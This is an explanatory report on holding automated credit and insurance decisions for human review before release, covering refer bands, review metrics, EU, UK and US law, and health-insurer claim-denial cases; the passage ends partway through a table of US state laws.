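# Human review of automated credit and insurance decisions before they reach the customer

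## What does it mean to hold an automated decision for human review?

Banks, card companies and insurers use software to make many of their decisions about consumers, such as whether to lend and at what rate, whether to offer cover, and whether to pay a claim. A firm can add a *review gate*, or *hold*, which is a step at which an automated decision waits for a person's approval before it takes effect or goes to the customer. *Release* is the moment when the customer learns of the decision or the decision takes effect, whichever comes first. In *straight-through processing*, a case goes from application or claim to release with no human step.

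A firm holds an automated decision for human review because it may have decided wrongly about its own customer. Banks also hold payments that look fraudulent, but they do so because a thief may be behind the payment.

### One loan and one claim

An applicant asks an online lender for £5,000 over three years. (This case and the claim below are illustrations with made-up figures.) Her form gives her income, rent and employer. The lender adds her credit file, which it buys from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of how people have repaid past debts. A statistical model turns this data into a score, a single number that represents how likely she is to repay. The software then checks policy rules, which are conditions that apply however good her score is, such as a minimum age or a ceiling on repayments as a share of income. If she passes, it compares her score with the cut-off,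 the lowest score at which the lender wants to lend, and produces a proposed decision to lend the £5,000, refuse, or lend £3,000 instead. The last step is release, when the lender emails her the decision, shows it in the app or sends the money.

A home insurance claim follows much the same process. A customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined two carpets and claims £1,400. The software retrieves the policy, the photographs and the repair quote, and a model estimates the damage at £900. The software then applies the policy rules, which check that cover was in force on the day and that no exclusion applies, and deduct the £250 excess, the part of any loss that the customer bears. The cut-off here is £1,000. A human adjuster handles larger losses from the start, and the software calculates the payment for anything below that amount. It proposes to pay £650, which the customer would receive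 within minutes if there were no gate. With a gate, a claims handler opens the file first, notices that the model never received the photographs of the second carpet, and raises the payment to £1,150. This is an *override*, a reviewer's change to the outcome that the system proposed.

An *adverse decision* is a refusal, a reduced amount or worse terms, rather than approval as requested. The £650 was an adverse decision, and so is a loan of £3,000 to someone who asked for £5,000.

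Mistakes can enter anywhere in this chain. A credit file may mix up two people with the same name, or a programmer may have coded a policy rule wrongly. But a gate can sit only between the proposed decision and its release, because before then there is nothing to approve. A clerk who checks payslips before the model runs is improving the data, not reviewing a decision. The firm can choose which proposed decisions to hold, for example all of them, only adverse ones, or only those on claims above a certain sum.

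An automated decision is held for human review only if it cannot reach the customer until someone approves it. Two similar designs do not meet this definition. In one, the app shows "declined" while the file waits in a reviewer's queue, so the customer already has the decision. In the other, the software sends the refusal after 24 hours even if nobody has opened the file, so the decision is only delayed.

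### Advice, sampling and appeal

Three other arrangements also involve a person in an automated decision and are easy to confuse with a gate. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the staff member does nothing.

When software only advises, an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to take on a loan or a risk, reads its score alongside the rest of the file and decides every application herself. If she does nothing, no decision is made. At a gate, the software has already chosen an outcome, and if she does nothing, that outcome remains complete but unsent. This difference can disappear in a busy office, because an underwriter who copies the recommendation every time is only approving it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. UK data-protection law therefore requires *meaningful human involvement*,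 meaning that a person really took part in the decision, before it counts as not solely automated. Firms also owe legal duties to their retail customers, which this report calls *consumer-protection duties* whatever the country. In the UK, these include the *Consumer Duty*, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

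Sampling checks decisions that customers have already received. A quality team might read one in fifty of last month's refusals, and all of the refusals stand unless the team acts. If the team does its work well, it may find a faulty policy rule and get it fixed for next month's applicants, and the firm can write to the people it wronged, but the first wrong letter will already have gone out.

An appeal also comes after the decision is released, and the customer has to start it. Staff review a case only when someone objects, so the firm learns nothing about customers who were wrongly refused, assumed the refusal was correct, and went elsewhere.

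### The refer band

Lenders have long used human judgement alongside credit scoring. A lender sets two cut-off scores rather than one. It automatically approves applications above the upper cut-off, automatically refuses those below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. This middle range is called the *refer band*.

A small example shows why a lender might hold a decision for review. Suppose the lender earns £400 on a loan that is repaid and loses £3,600 on one that defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the lender breaks even when 400 × (1 − *p*) = 3,600 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.10, or nine good borrowers for every bad one. Suppose also that a score of 600 represents those nine-to-one odds, and that every further 20 points double the odds.

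| Score | Good borrowers per bad one | Chance of default | Expected profit per loan | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 2.25 | 30.8% | −£831 | Refuse |
| 580 | 4.5 | 18.2% | −£327 | Refer |
| 600 | 9 | 10.0% | £0 | Refer |
| 620 | 18 | 5.3% | +£189 | Approve |
| 640 | 36 | 2.7% | +£292 | Approve |

With a single cut-off at 600, the software would refuse an applicant who scores 598 and approve one who scores 602, although their chances of default differ by little more than one percentage point. Close to the cut-off, a small new fact can change the right decision. A payslip showing a recent pay rise might add 15 points, enough to approve someone at 590 but not someone at 500. The lender therefore has staff review the applications where a review is most likely to change the decision. If 10,000 people apply in a month, and 5,500 score 620 or more while 2,500 score below 580, staff review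 the 2,000 in between and the software decides the other 80%.

However, no one reviews the 2,500 lowest-scoring refusals before they go out. The band helps with close decisions where the score is about right, but it does much less to catch bad data. A stranger's unpaid debt on a credit file may lower an applicant's score by 100 points as easily as by 15, and a 100-point drop can take the applicant past the band into automatic refusal.

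A refer band counts as a review gate only if files reach the reviewer as proposed refusals awaiting sign-off. If they are marked only "refer", the software has proposed no decision, and the underwriter decides each case herself with the score as advice. Both set-ups can send the same 2,000 files to the same people.

The example can also show how to measure a gate's performance. Suppose each file in the band does carry a proposed outcome, and 300 of the 2,000 proposals are wrong, meaning that the lender's own policy, applied to the true facts, would give a different answer. Reviewers correct 180 of them, so their *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers correct, is 60%. They also change 85 of the 1,700 proposals that were right, so their *spoil rate*, the share of the system's right decisions that reviewers wrongly change, is 5%. Wrong decisions fall from 300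 to 205. Even a 5% spoil rate cancels nearly half of the reviewers' corrections here, because the system made far more right decisions than wrong ones.

In practice a lender rarely knows that the number is 300. It is worst placed to know among its refusals, since a person who never got the loan never shows whether she would have repaid it. One way round the problem is the *seeded case*, a test case with a known error that the firm places in a reviewer's queue to measure the catch rate.

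### From the loan officer to the second look

Before lenders automated these decisions, a loan officer read the application, perhaps met the applicant, and decided. Lenders call this older method judgemental underwriting. Scorecards, tables of points that statisticians derive from records of past loans, spread through consumer credit in the second half of the twentieth century. Lenders used them to decide the clear cases and referred the unclear ones to people.

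US mortgage lenders had another reason to give applications a second look in the early 1990s, when newly available federal data showed that black and Hispanic applicants were two to three times as likely as white applicants to be turned down. According to a retrospective by the Boston Fed (2020), a regional arm of the US central bank, lenders argued that the gap was explained by factors missing from the data they reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including credit histories, debt burdens and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) tested that argument by gathering the missing variables for the Boston market. The added information accounted for much of the difference, but race still had a significant effect on an applicant's chance of getting a mortgage after the economists had allowed for it.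 A later reply to the study's critics, also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, credits the study with causing many institutions to review their lending practices and supervisory agencies to change how they examined lenders.

In second-look reviews, which belong to this period, another underwriter or a small committee reread the file before a refusal went out. They asked whether the first reader had missed something or had given this applicant less help than others got. In present terms, this is a gate on adverse decisions, except that a person proposed the decision instead of a machine. Unlike a refer band, it selects refusals however far they are from the cut-off. The Boston study provides a reason for second looks but no evidence that they worked, because it measured refusals.

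*The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending* (Bostic, 1996) reexamined the Boston findings and found significant racial differences only among "marginal" applicants, not among people with higher incomes or no credit problems. The pattern was mixed, as minority applicants fared worse on the ratio of debt to income but better on the ratio of loan to property value. Marginal applicants are roughly the people whom a refer band sends to a human reviewer, so this result counts against treating human review as the safe part of the process. It doesn't establish that referral brings discrimination back in, because the study covered mortgages in one city and had no refer band to observe.

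### The approver's place

Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the FCA's board, sorts uses of AI by five roles a human can have. The *operator* uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a file. The *collaborator* plans and acts together with it. The *consultant* gets options and a recommendation from the AI, and decides. The *approver* authorises actions that the AI has prepared. The *observer* sets limits in advance and monitors the output.

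A review gate puts its reviewer in the approver's role. An underwriter who gets advice from software on every case is a consultant, in the scheme's rather unusual sense of the word, and a team that samples decisions after release is an observer. The boundaries between these roles are not always clear. Mills's examples of the consultant's role include AI that recommends specialist lending decisions while underwriters guide the "edge cases". If underwriters see only the edge cases, the arrangement looks a lot like a refer band, and it is unclear who, if anyone, decides the rest.

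Mills expects firms to assign human reviewers according to risk, with more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or affect what a customer gets. The options he lists are approval before action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception. Only approval before action always holds a decision until a person has reviewed it. Review by exception does so only if the exceptional case waits for the reviewer.

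He also distinguishes autonomy from automation, using the example of a lender that already assesses loan applications automatically and replaces its old scorecard with an AI model. The model may be better or worse at predicting default, but the human role does not change, because no one was doing the task before. The scheme measures what people have stopped doing, not how many decisions reach customers without human involvement, so a lender could score low on new autonomy while refusing thousands of applicants a month by straight-through processing.

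### What UK firms report

That distinction matters for reading the most recent survey of UK practice, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 86% said they use AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares this with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022 and describes adoption as growing rapidly. That may well be true, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between 2024 and 2026, so those changes account for part of the eleven-point rise.

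The findings on AI agents (systems that can take steps towards a goal by themselves) come from a smaller group, the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Turner (2026), in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, reports that 80% of these firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Of the 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy. These categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes or planned to within a year, and the same limit applied to executing trades and to initiating payments.

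The 22% is the survey's closest figure to a count of review gates, but it is a poor approximation. It covers all kinds of agents, and the most widely deployed kinds were for office productivity and writing code, so a firm in that group may be holding software changes for approval but no decisions about customers.

These percentages describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and a few firms accounted for much of the activity. According to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. The low figures for autonomy also cover only agents, so a lender whose scorecard has been turning down applicants for twenty years with no human step could truthfully report that it has no agents.

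## When does the law require a person before a credit decision takes effect?

Whether a lender may lawfully refuse applicants by straight-through processing depends largely on where the applicants live. The strictest rules require a person to take part before the decision takes effect. Other rules let the software decide alone but give the customer a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. The most lenient rules don't require human review at any stage, only that the lender tell the customer that it has refused her and why.

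Only the strictest kind of rule gives a lender a legal reason to have a person review automated decisions before they take effect. Even then, the lender can comply without such a review by having underwriters decide every case themselves, with the score as advice. Legislators rarely impose this kind of rule without exceptions.

### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

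The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, even though the word "right" suggests that an applicant has to claim it. A firm can therefore break Article 22 even if no customer objects. The judgment is better known as SCHUFA, after the credit bureau involved.

Despite the prohibition, a firm may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has given explicit consent. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, which is hard to show when a lender offers no other way to apply. Most lenders will therefore rely on the contract exception, but it is open to dispute whether full automation is "necessary". A lender with 10,000 applications a month can argue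 that it could not answer them all promptly by hand. A critic can reply that loan officers did this work for decades, and that automation makes it cheaper but is not necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would apply the exception even where a person could have made the decision.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent to automate a decision must let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. Under these exceptions, therefore, a person does not have to review the decision before it reaches the customer, but must be available afterwards if she asks.

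Article 22 covers favorable decisions as well as adverse ones. An approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so a lender that holds only refusals for human review still needs an exception to cover the loans its software grants.

### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether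 producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met the article's three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which SCHUFA's scoring plainly did. Third, it must significantly affect the person. On this point the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" to grant, refuse or end credit.

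Their main reason was that the applicant would otherwise get no explanation of how her score was calculated. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, only the bank would have to explain the method to her, and it could not do so because banks generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores.

Under the ruling, a lender's human review may come too late, because a bank clerk who signs off each refusal has taken no part in producing the score, which is the decision that Article 22 regulates. Boardman, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the bureau, not on the lender alone. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* goes further, saying the judgment applies even where bank staff took part, because they followed the score almost every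 time. That is an inference, since the judges made no finding about how bank staff worked. But it fits their test, which depends on how closely refusals track low scores, and a clerk who always agrees with the score does not change that.

Suppose a bureau's score alone caused all 2,500 automatic refusals in the earlier refer-band example. (The override figures here are made up too.) If a clerk opens every file and reverses 10 refusals, 99.6% of the low scores still end in refusal, which must count as almost all. If underwriters with payslips and bank statements reverse 750, the figure drops to 70%, and the lender can argue that the score was one input among several. The CJEU set no percentage, so nobody can say where the cutoff lies between 70% and 99.6%.

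Under this test, a careful reviewer can look the same as a careless one, because both will agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. The rate of agreement shows how much influence the score has, but not whether anybody checked it.

After SCHUFA, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if one of the exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether German law on scoring met the conditions for such an exception, and the CJEU left that court to decide. The ruling does not deal directly with a lender that builds its own scorecard and buys only the raw credit file. That lender controls the whole process from data to refusal, so the issue is whether a person took a real part in the refusal.

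A second judgment, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), concerned what the customer can find out. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the outcome may be. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judgment does not require a person to review the decision before it takes effect, but it makes a later review more useful, since an applicant who learns that an unpaid debt of €900 lowered her score can answer that the debt is not hers.

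### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

EU lenders now have a second duty, specific to credit. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the revised Consumer Credit Directive, requires lenders to thoroughly assess a consumer's ability to repay before making any credit agreement. Where that assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer has a right to human intervention, which means she can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

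"Involves" covers far more decisions than the GDPR's "solely". An underwriter who reads payslips before deciding a refer-band case has taken a real part in the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. But the assessment still involved a score, so the customer keeps the rights in Article 18. The same is true of a refusal that has already passed through a review gate. A lender that holds every refusal for review must therefore review it again if the customer asks, although Article 18 does not prevent the same underwriter from doing both reviews.

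A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment is based on automated processing, the lender must also tell her that, along with her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. On the natural reading, a proposed refusal in a reviewer's queue is not yet a rejection, but a lender that left files there for weeks would find it hard to claim that it had acted without delay.

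Article 18 may also give lenders a reason to review approvals before releasing them. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. Once the agreement exists, the lender cannot cancel it or change it to her detriment on the grounds that it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. Release is therefore the last point at which the lender can correct a mistaken approval, whereas a wrongly refused applicant can still ask for a review afterwards. The directive does not, however, require a person to check approvals before release.

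The directive covers credit of up to €100,000 and has no lower limit, so it includes many "buy now, pay later" plans, as The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains. Lenders offering these plans often decide within seconds at an online checkout. A general duty to hold decisions for review would slow these decisions, but a right to review afterwards does not.

Member states had to pass their national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for not notifying it that they had fully written the directive into national law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package*. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against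 Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists the states, which are all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

Some of the 23 have since adopted rules. Ireland's regulations apply from 20 November 2026, The Legal 500 reports. Austria's parliament passed its law in May 2026, to take effect on the same day, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026). Spain had no law in place on that date, Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026), a news article that draws on industry surveys, lists Portugal as pending too. It says Italy has published its decree but allows an adaptation period that may depend on further rules from the Bank of Italy.

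These delays matter because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive against a private firm until her country has put it into national law. A refused applicant in Madrid can already rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but not on the wider right in Article 18 of the directive. National parliaments may also have little room to use consumer credit law to require human review before every refusal. According to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, the directive is fully harmonising, so states may not, in principle, add different rules in the areas it regulates, even to help consumers.

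### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. While the Act was still a proposal, the compliance firm Global Relay noted that the right to human intervention in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive responds to the same concern about AI in credit assessment. Under the adopted Act, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance are also high-risk. A model that estimates the damage from a burst pipe under a home policy is outside both categories.

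The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will not oblige a lender to hold each decision for a person to review. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output, and Article 26 requires the firms that use them to assign that oversight to competent staff. Lawmakers required two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for certain biometric identification systems, and did not extend that duty to credit. A lender that monitors its scorecard, can stop it and can reverse its decisions could therefore comply even if nobody reads most refusals before they go out.

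### The UK's change from prohibition to challenge

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, and later loosened that article. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the earlier rules too complex and wanted to remove hurdles to innovation and efficiency while keeping safeguards against unfairness. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) describes a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and adds that it does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

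A UK lender can now use software alone to refuse the applicant for £5,000, without her consent and without showing that automation is necessary. It must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act sets no deadline for any of these, though ministers can add one by regulations.

The prohibition survives mainly for special-category data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, software may make it alone only if the customer has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A lender could run into this rule by accident if its model reads an applicant's bank transactions and picks up union subscriptions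 or payments to a clinic. If those entries affect the result, the lender may need to involve a person before releasing the decision. In the EU, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive keeps special-category data out of the credit assessment altogether, so lenders there cannot solve the problem by adding a reviewer.

In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, Public Law Project objected that, except for decisions using special-category data, the reform removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The charity also warned that Parliament risked missing a chance to improve and clarify the remaining safeguards.

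A further objection is that the Act never defines "meaningful" human involvement. A lender could have a clerk approve the software's refusals at 200 an hour, or 18 seconds each, and claim that the safeguards do not apply because a person decided. All 2,500 refusals would take her 12.5 hours a month. If the lender instead applied the safeguards honestly, 3% of refused applicants asked for human intervention, and each case took 20 minutes, the work would take 25 hours a month. On these figures, which are made up but not absurd, token review would take half as much time as complying with the law.

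Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) determined the result. For the clerk with 18 seconds, it determined nearly everything. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also contains a much weaker test, which applies only to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The clerk would pass that test because she has a button to press. Parliament wrote a different test for lenders, so "meaningful" has to require more than an opportunity. Ministers can also specify by regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026),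 a report for London's public sector, describes the standard as review that is timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a "token gesture".

The objection is stronger on detection. If the lender tells an applicant that a person decided her case, she has little reason to suspect otherwise and may never learn that she could have demanded a real review. Because the reform lets lenders automate decisions openly, they have less reason to fake a review, but they also face a smaller penalty if caught. Under the old Article 22, token review could leave a lender with an unlawful decision unless an exception applied. Now the automated refusal is usually lawful in itself, and the breach is the failure to provide the required safeguards.

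It is also unsettled whether a UK credit bureau's score can itself be a decision. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

### Reasons in the United States, and review in Colorado

US federal law has the lightest requirements. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within a set time. The lender must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must name the factors that mattered most, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt, and not just state that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Neither the statute nor the regulation requires a person to review the file before or after the decision is released.

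Regulation B affects what a lender must explain when it refuses an applicant in the refer band, the range of middling scores it sends to an underwriter. Under the official commentary, when software refuses an applicant outright, the reasons given must come from the factors it scored. When an underwriter refuses an applicant in the refer band, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's own assessment. An underwriter who records no reasons therefore leaves the lender with an incomplete notice.

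Colorado goes further than federal law. In 2024 it passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems, and on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that the change was partly a response to federal pressure, including a task force to challenge state AI laws. The new law covers lending decisions in which automated technology plays more than a minor role and affects the outcome. Like the EU's credit directive, it therefore applies to decisions that a person makes with the help of a score.

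After an adverse outcome, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, though the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification may matter a great deal, because a lender could argue that an hour of an underwriter's time is not commercially reasonable for a $300 loan. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits the qualification.

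Unlike the UK Act, the Colorado statute defines the review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's output and must not accept it by default. The clerk with 18 seconds per file would fail several of these requirements. An applicant who gets an inadequate review cannot sue under the new law, because only the state attorney general can enforce it. If the violation can be corrected, the lender usually has 60 days to do so before the attorney general can take action.

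The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Skadden says this date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. The statute requires him to adopt them by then, but its commencement clause does not make the date depend on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identifies a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI as another possible cause of delay.

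### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction and rule | Is a person required? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Before release, unless an exception applies; then on request after | Applies to solely automated decisions, including a bureau's score if the lender draws strongly on it |
| EU, Consumer Credit Directive Article 18 | On request after | Applies where the assessment involves automated processing; depends on national law |
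| EU, AI Act | Neither, for an individual decision | Requires effective human oversight of the system; from 2 December 2027 |
| UK, special-category data | Before release, unless an exception applies; then on request after | Applies even if only part of the decision rests on such data |
| UK, other personal data | On request after | Applies to solely automated significant decisions since 5 February 2026 |
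| US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Neither | Requires notice and specific reasons |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | On request after an adverse outcome | Only as far as commercially reasonable; from 1 January 2027 |

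## When must a person decide before an insurer refuses a claim or cover?

Insurance laws are more likely than credit laws to require a person to act before a decision reaches the customer, but usually only if the decision goes against the customer. Software may pay a claim in full without human involvement, but a person must approve a proposed refusal or reduction. Such a *one-sided gate* is common in the rules on claims and rare in those on underwriting and pricing.

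### Automatic payment, human refusal

Suppose an insurer's software handles 1,000 home claims a month (the figures are invented). It pays 800 in full and proposes to refuse or reduce the other 200, and 40 of those proposals are wrong. If reviewers have the same 60% catch rate and 5% spoil rate as in the refer-band example, they correct 24 of the 40 wrong proposals and wrongly change 8 of the 160 right ones. The number of customers who get less than they are owed falls from 40 to 16. The customers in the 8 spoiled decisions lose nothing, because the insurer pays them money it did not owe. Review in a lender's refer band is riskier for customers, because a reviewer there can also turn a correct approval into a refusal.

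Nobody checks the 800 automatic payments, and some will be too high. But the insurer bears that loss, at least until it raises premiums, and it can judge whether checking the payments is worth the cost.

EU law treated approvals and refusals differently before insurers used AI to handle claims. The 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed a firm to automate a decision about a contract if it granted the customer's request, and otherwise required safeguards such as letting the customer give her view. The GDPR dropped that distinction, but Germany restored it for insurance. Since May 2018, section 37 of the German Federal Data Protection Act has exempted decisions on benefits under an insurance contract from the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions if the insurer grants the request.

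Section 37 fills a gap in the GDPR's exception for contracts. When a driver injured in a car crash claims against the other driver's insurer, the exception does not apply because she has no contract with that company. Section 37 lets the insurer's software pay her in full. If the software proposes to pay half, a person must decide, unless she has explicitly consented to automation. The requirement for a human decision is weaker for the insurer's own policyholders, since the contract exception may still cover an automated refusal.

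Section 37 also lets an insurer use an automated decision to pay less than the customer asked for when the decision applies a binding scale of medical fees. The insurer must then offer her the same safeguards as under the contract exception, and tell her about them by the time it sends the decision. This exception makes sense if applying a fixed scale only takes arithmetic, though software can still apply the wrong fee from the scale.

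The UK has no rule that requires human review only for refusals. Its remaining prohibition on fully automated decisions depends on the type of data used. A travel insurer may therefore need a person's involvement, or one of the legal exceptions, before using software to refuse a claim for hospital treatment, which involves health data. A home insurer needs neither to refuse a claim for a burst pipe.

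It is harder to establish what companies do when the law does not require a person to decide. Lemonade, a US insurer known for automated claims, told investors in its 2020 share prospectus that its claims bot paid or declined about a third of claims by itself. In May 2021, after public criticism of its use of claimants' videos, the company wrote on its blog that it never lets AI reject claims. It may have changed its practice, or it may not count fixed rules as AI, such as a rule that declines any loss smaller than the excess. If it doesn't count them, customers could still get refusals that no person had seen.

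### Cigna and UnitedHealth

US health insurers made human review of refusals a political issue. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system proposed a refusal, and company doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Working from internal records, ProPublica reported that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment, and that it dealt with bills for treatment patients had already received.

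Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, ruling that the remaining allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. The judge did not decide whether they were true.

Relatives of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only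 refusals that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate for the tool.

Lawsuits over insurers' algorithms were still in the courts in May 2026, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a briefing from the US health policy organisation KFF. The briefing also describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing them individually. The administrator settled and set up a fund for patients, but the settlement is not a finding against it.

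According to ProPublica, a doctor at Cigna already signed every refusal before it went out. A law that required only a signature would therefore not have changed how Cigna refused claims.

### What US health-insurance laws require

Before the recent state laws, some federal programmes already required a person to make or review refusals, but not approvals. Under Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, someone with suitable expertise must make any decision by a managed care company to refuse a service. Under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people, a health professional must review refusals based on *medical necessity*, meaning whether the particular patient needs the treatment. As KFF explains, these insurers also may not use software that ignores the patient's circumstances to decide medical necessity.

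State legislatures have since written similar rules for private health insurance. California passed SB 1120 in 2024 and Arizona passed HB 2175 in 2025. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more. All nine laws appear below, along with one from Texas.

| State law | Main duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse on medical necessity | 1 January 2025 |
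| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, even partly | 1 September 2025 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Only a licensed health professional may refuse on medical necessity; AI may not be the sole means | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent medical judgement | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may do the initial review but may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading | 1 July 2026 |
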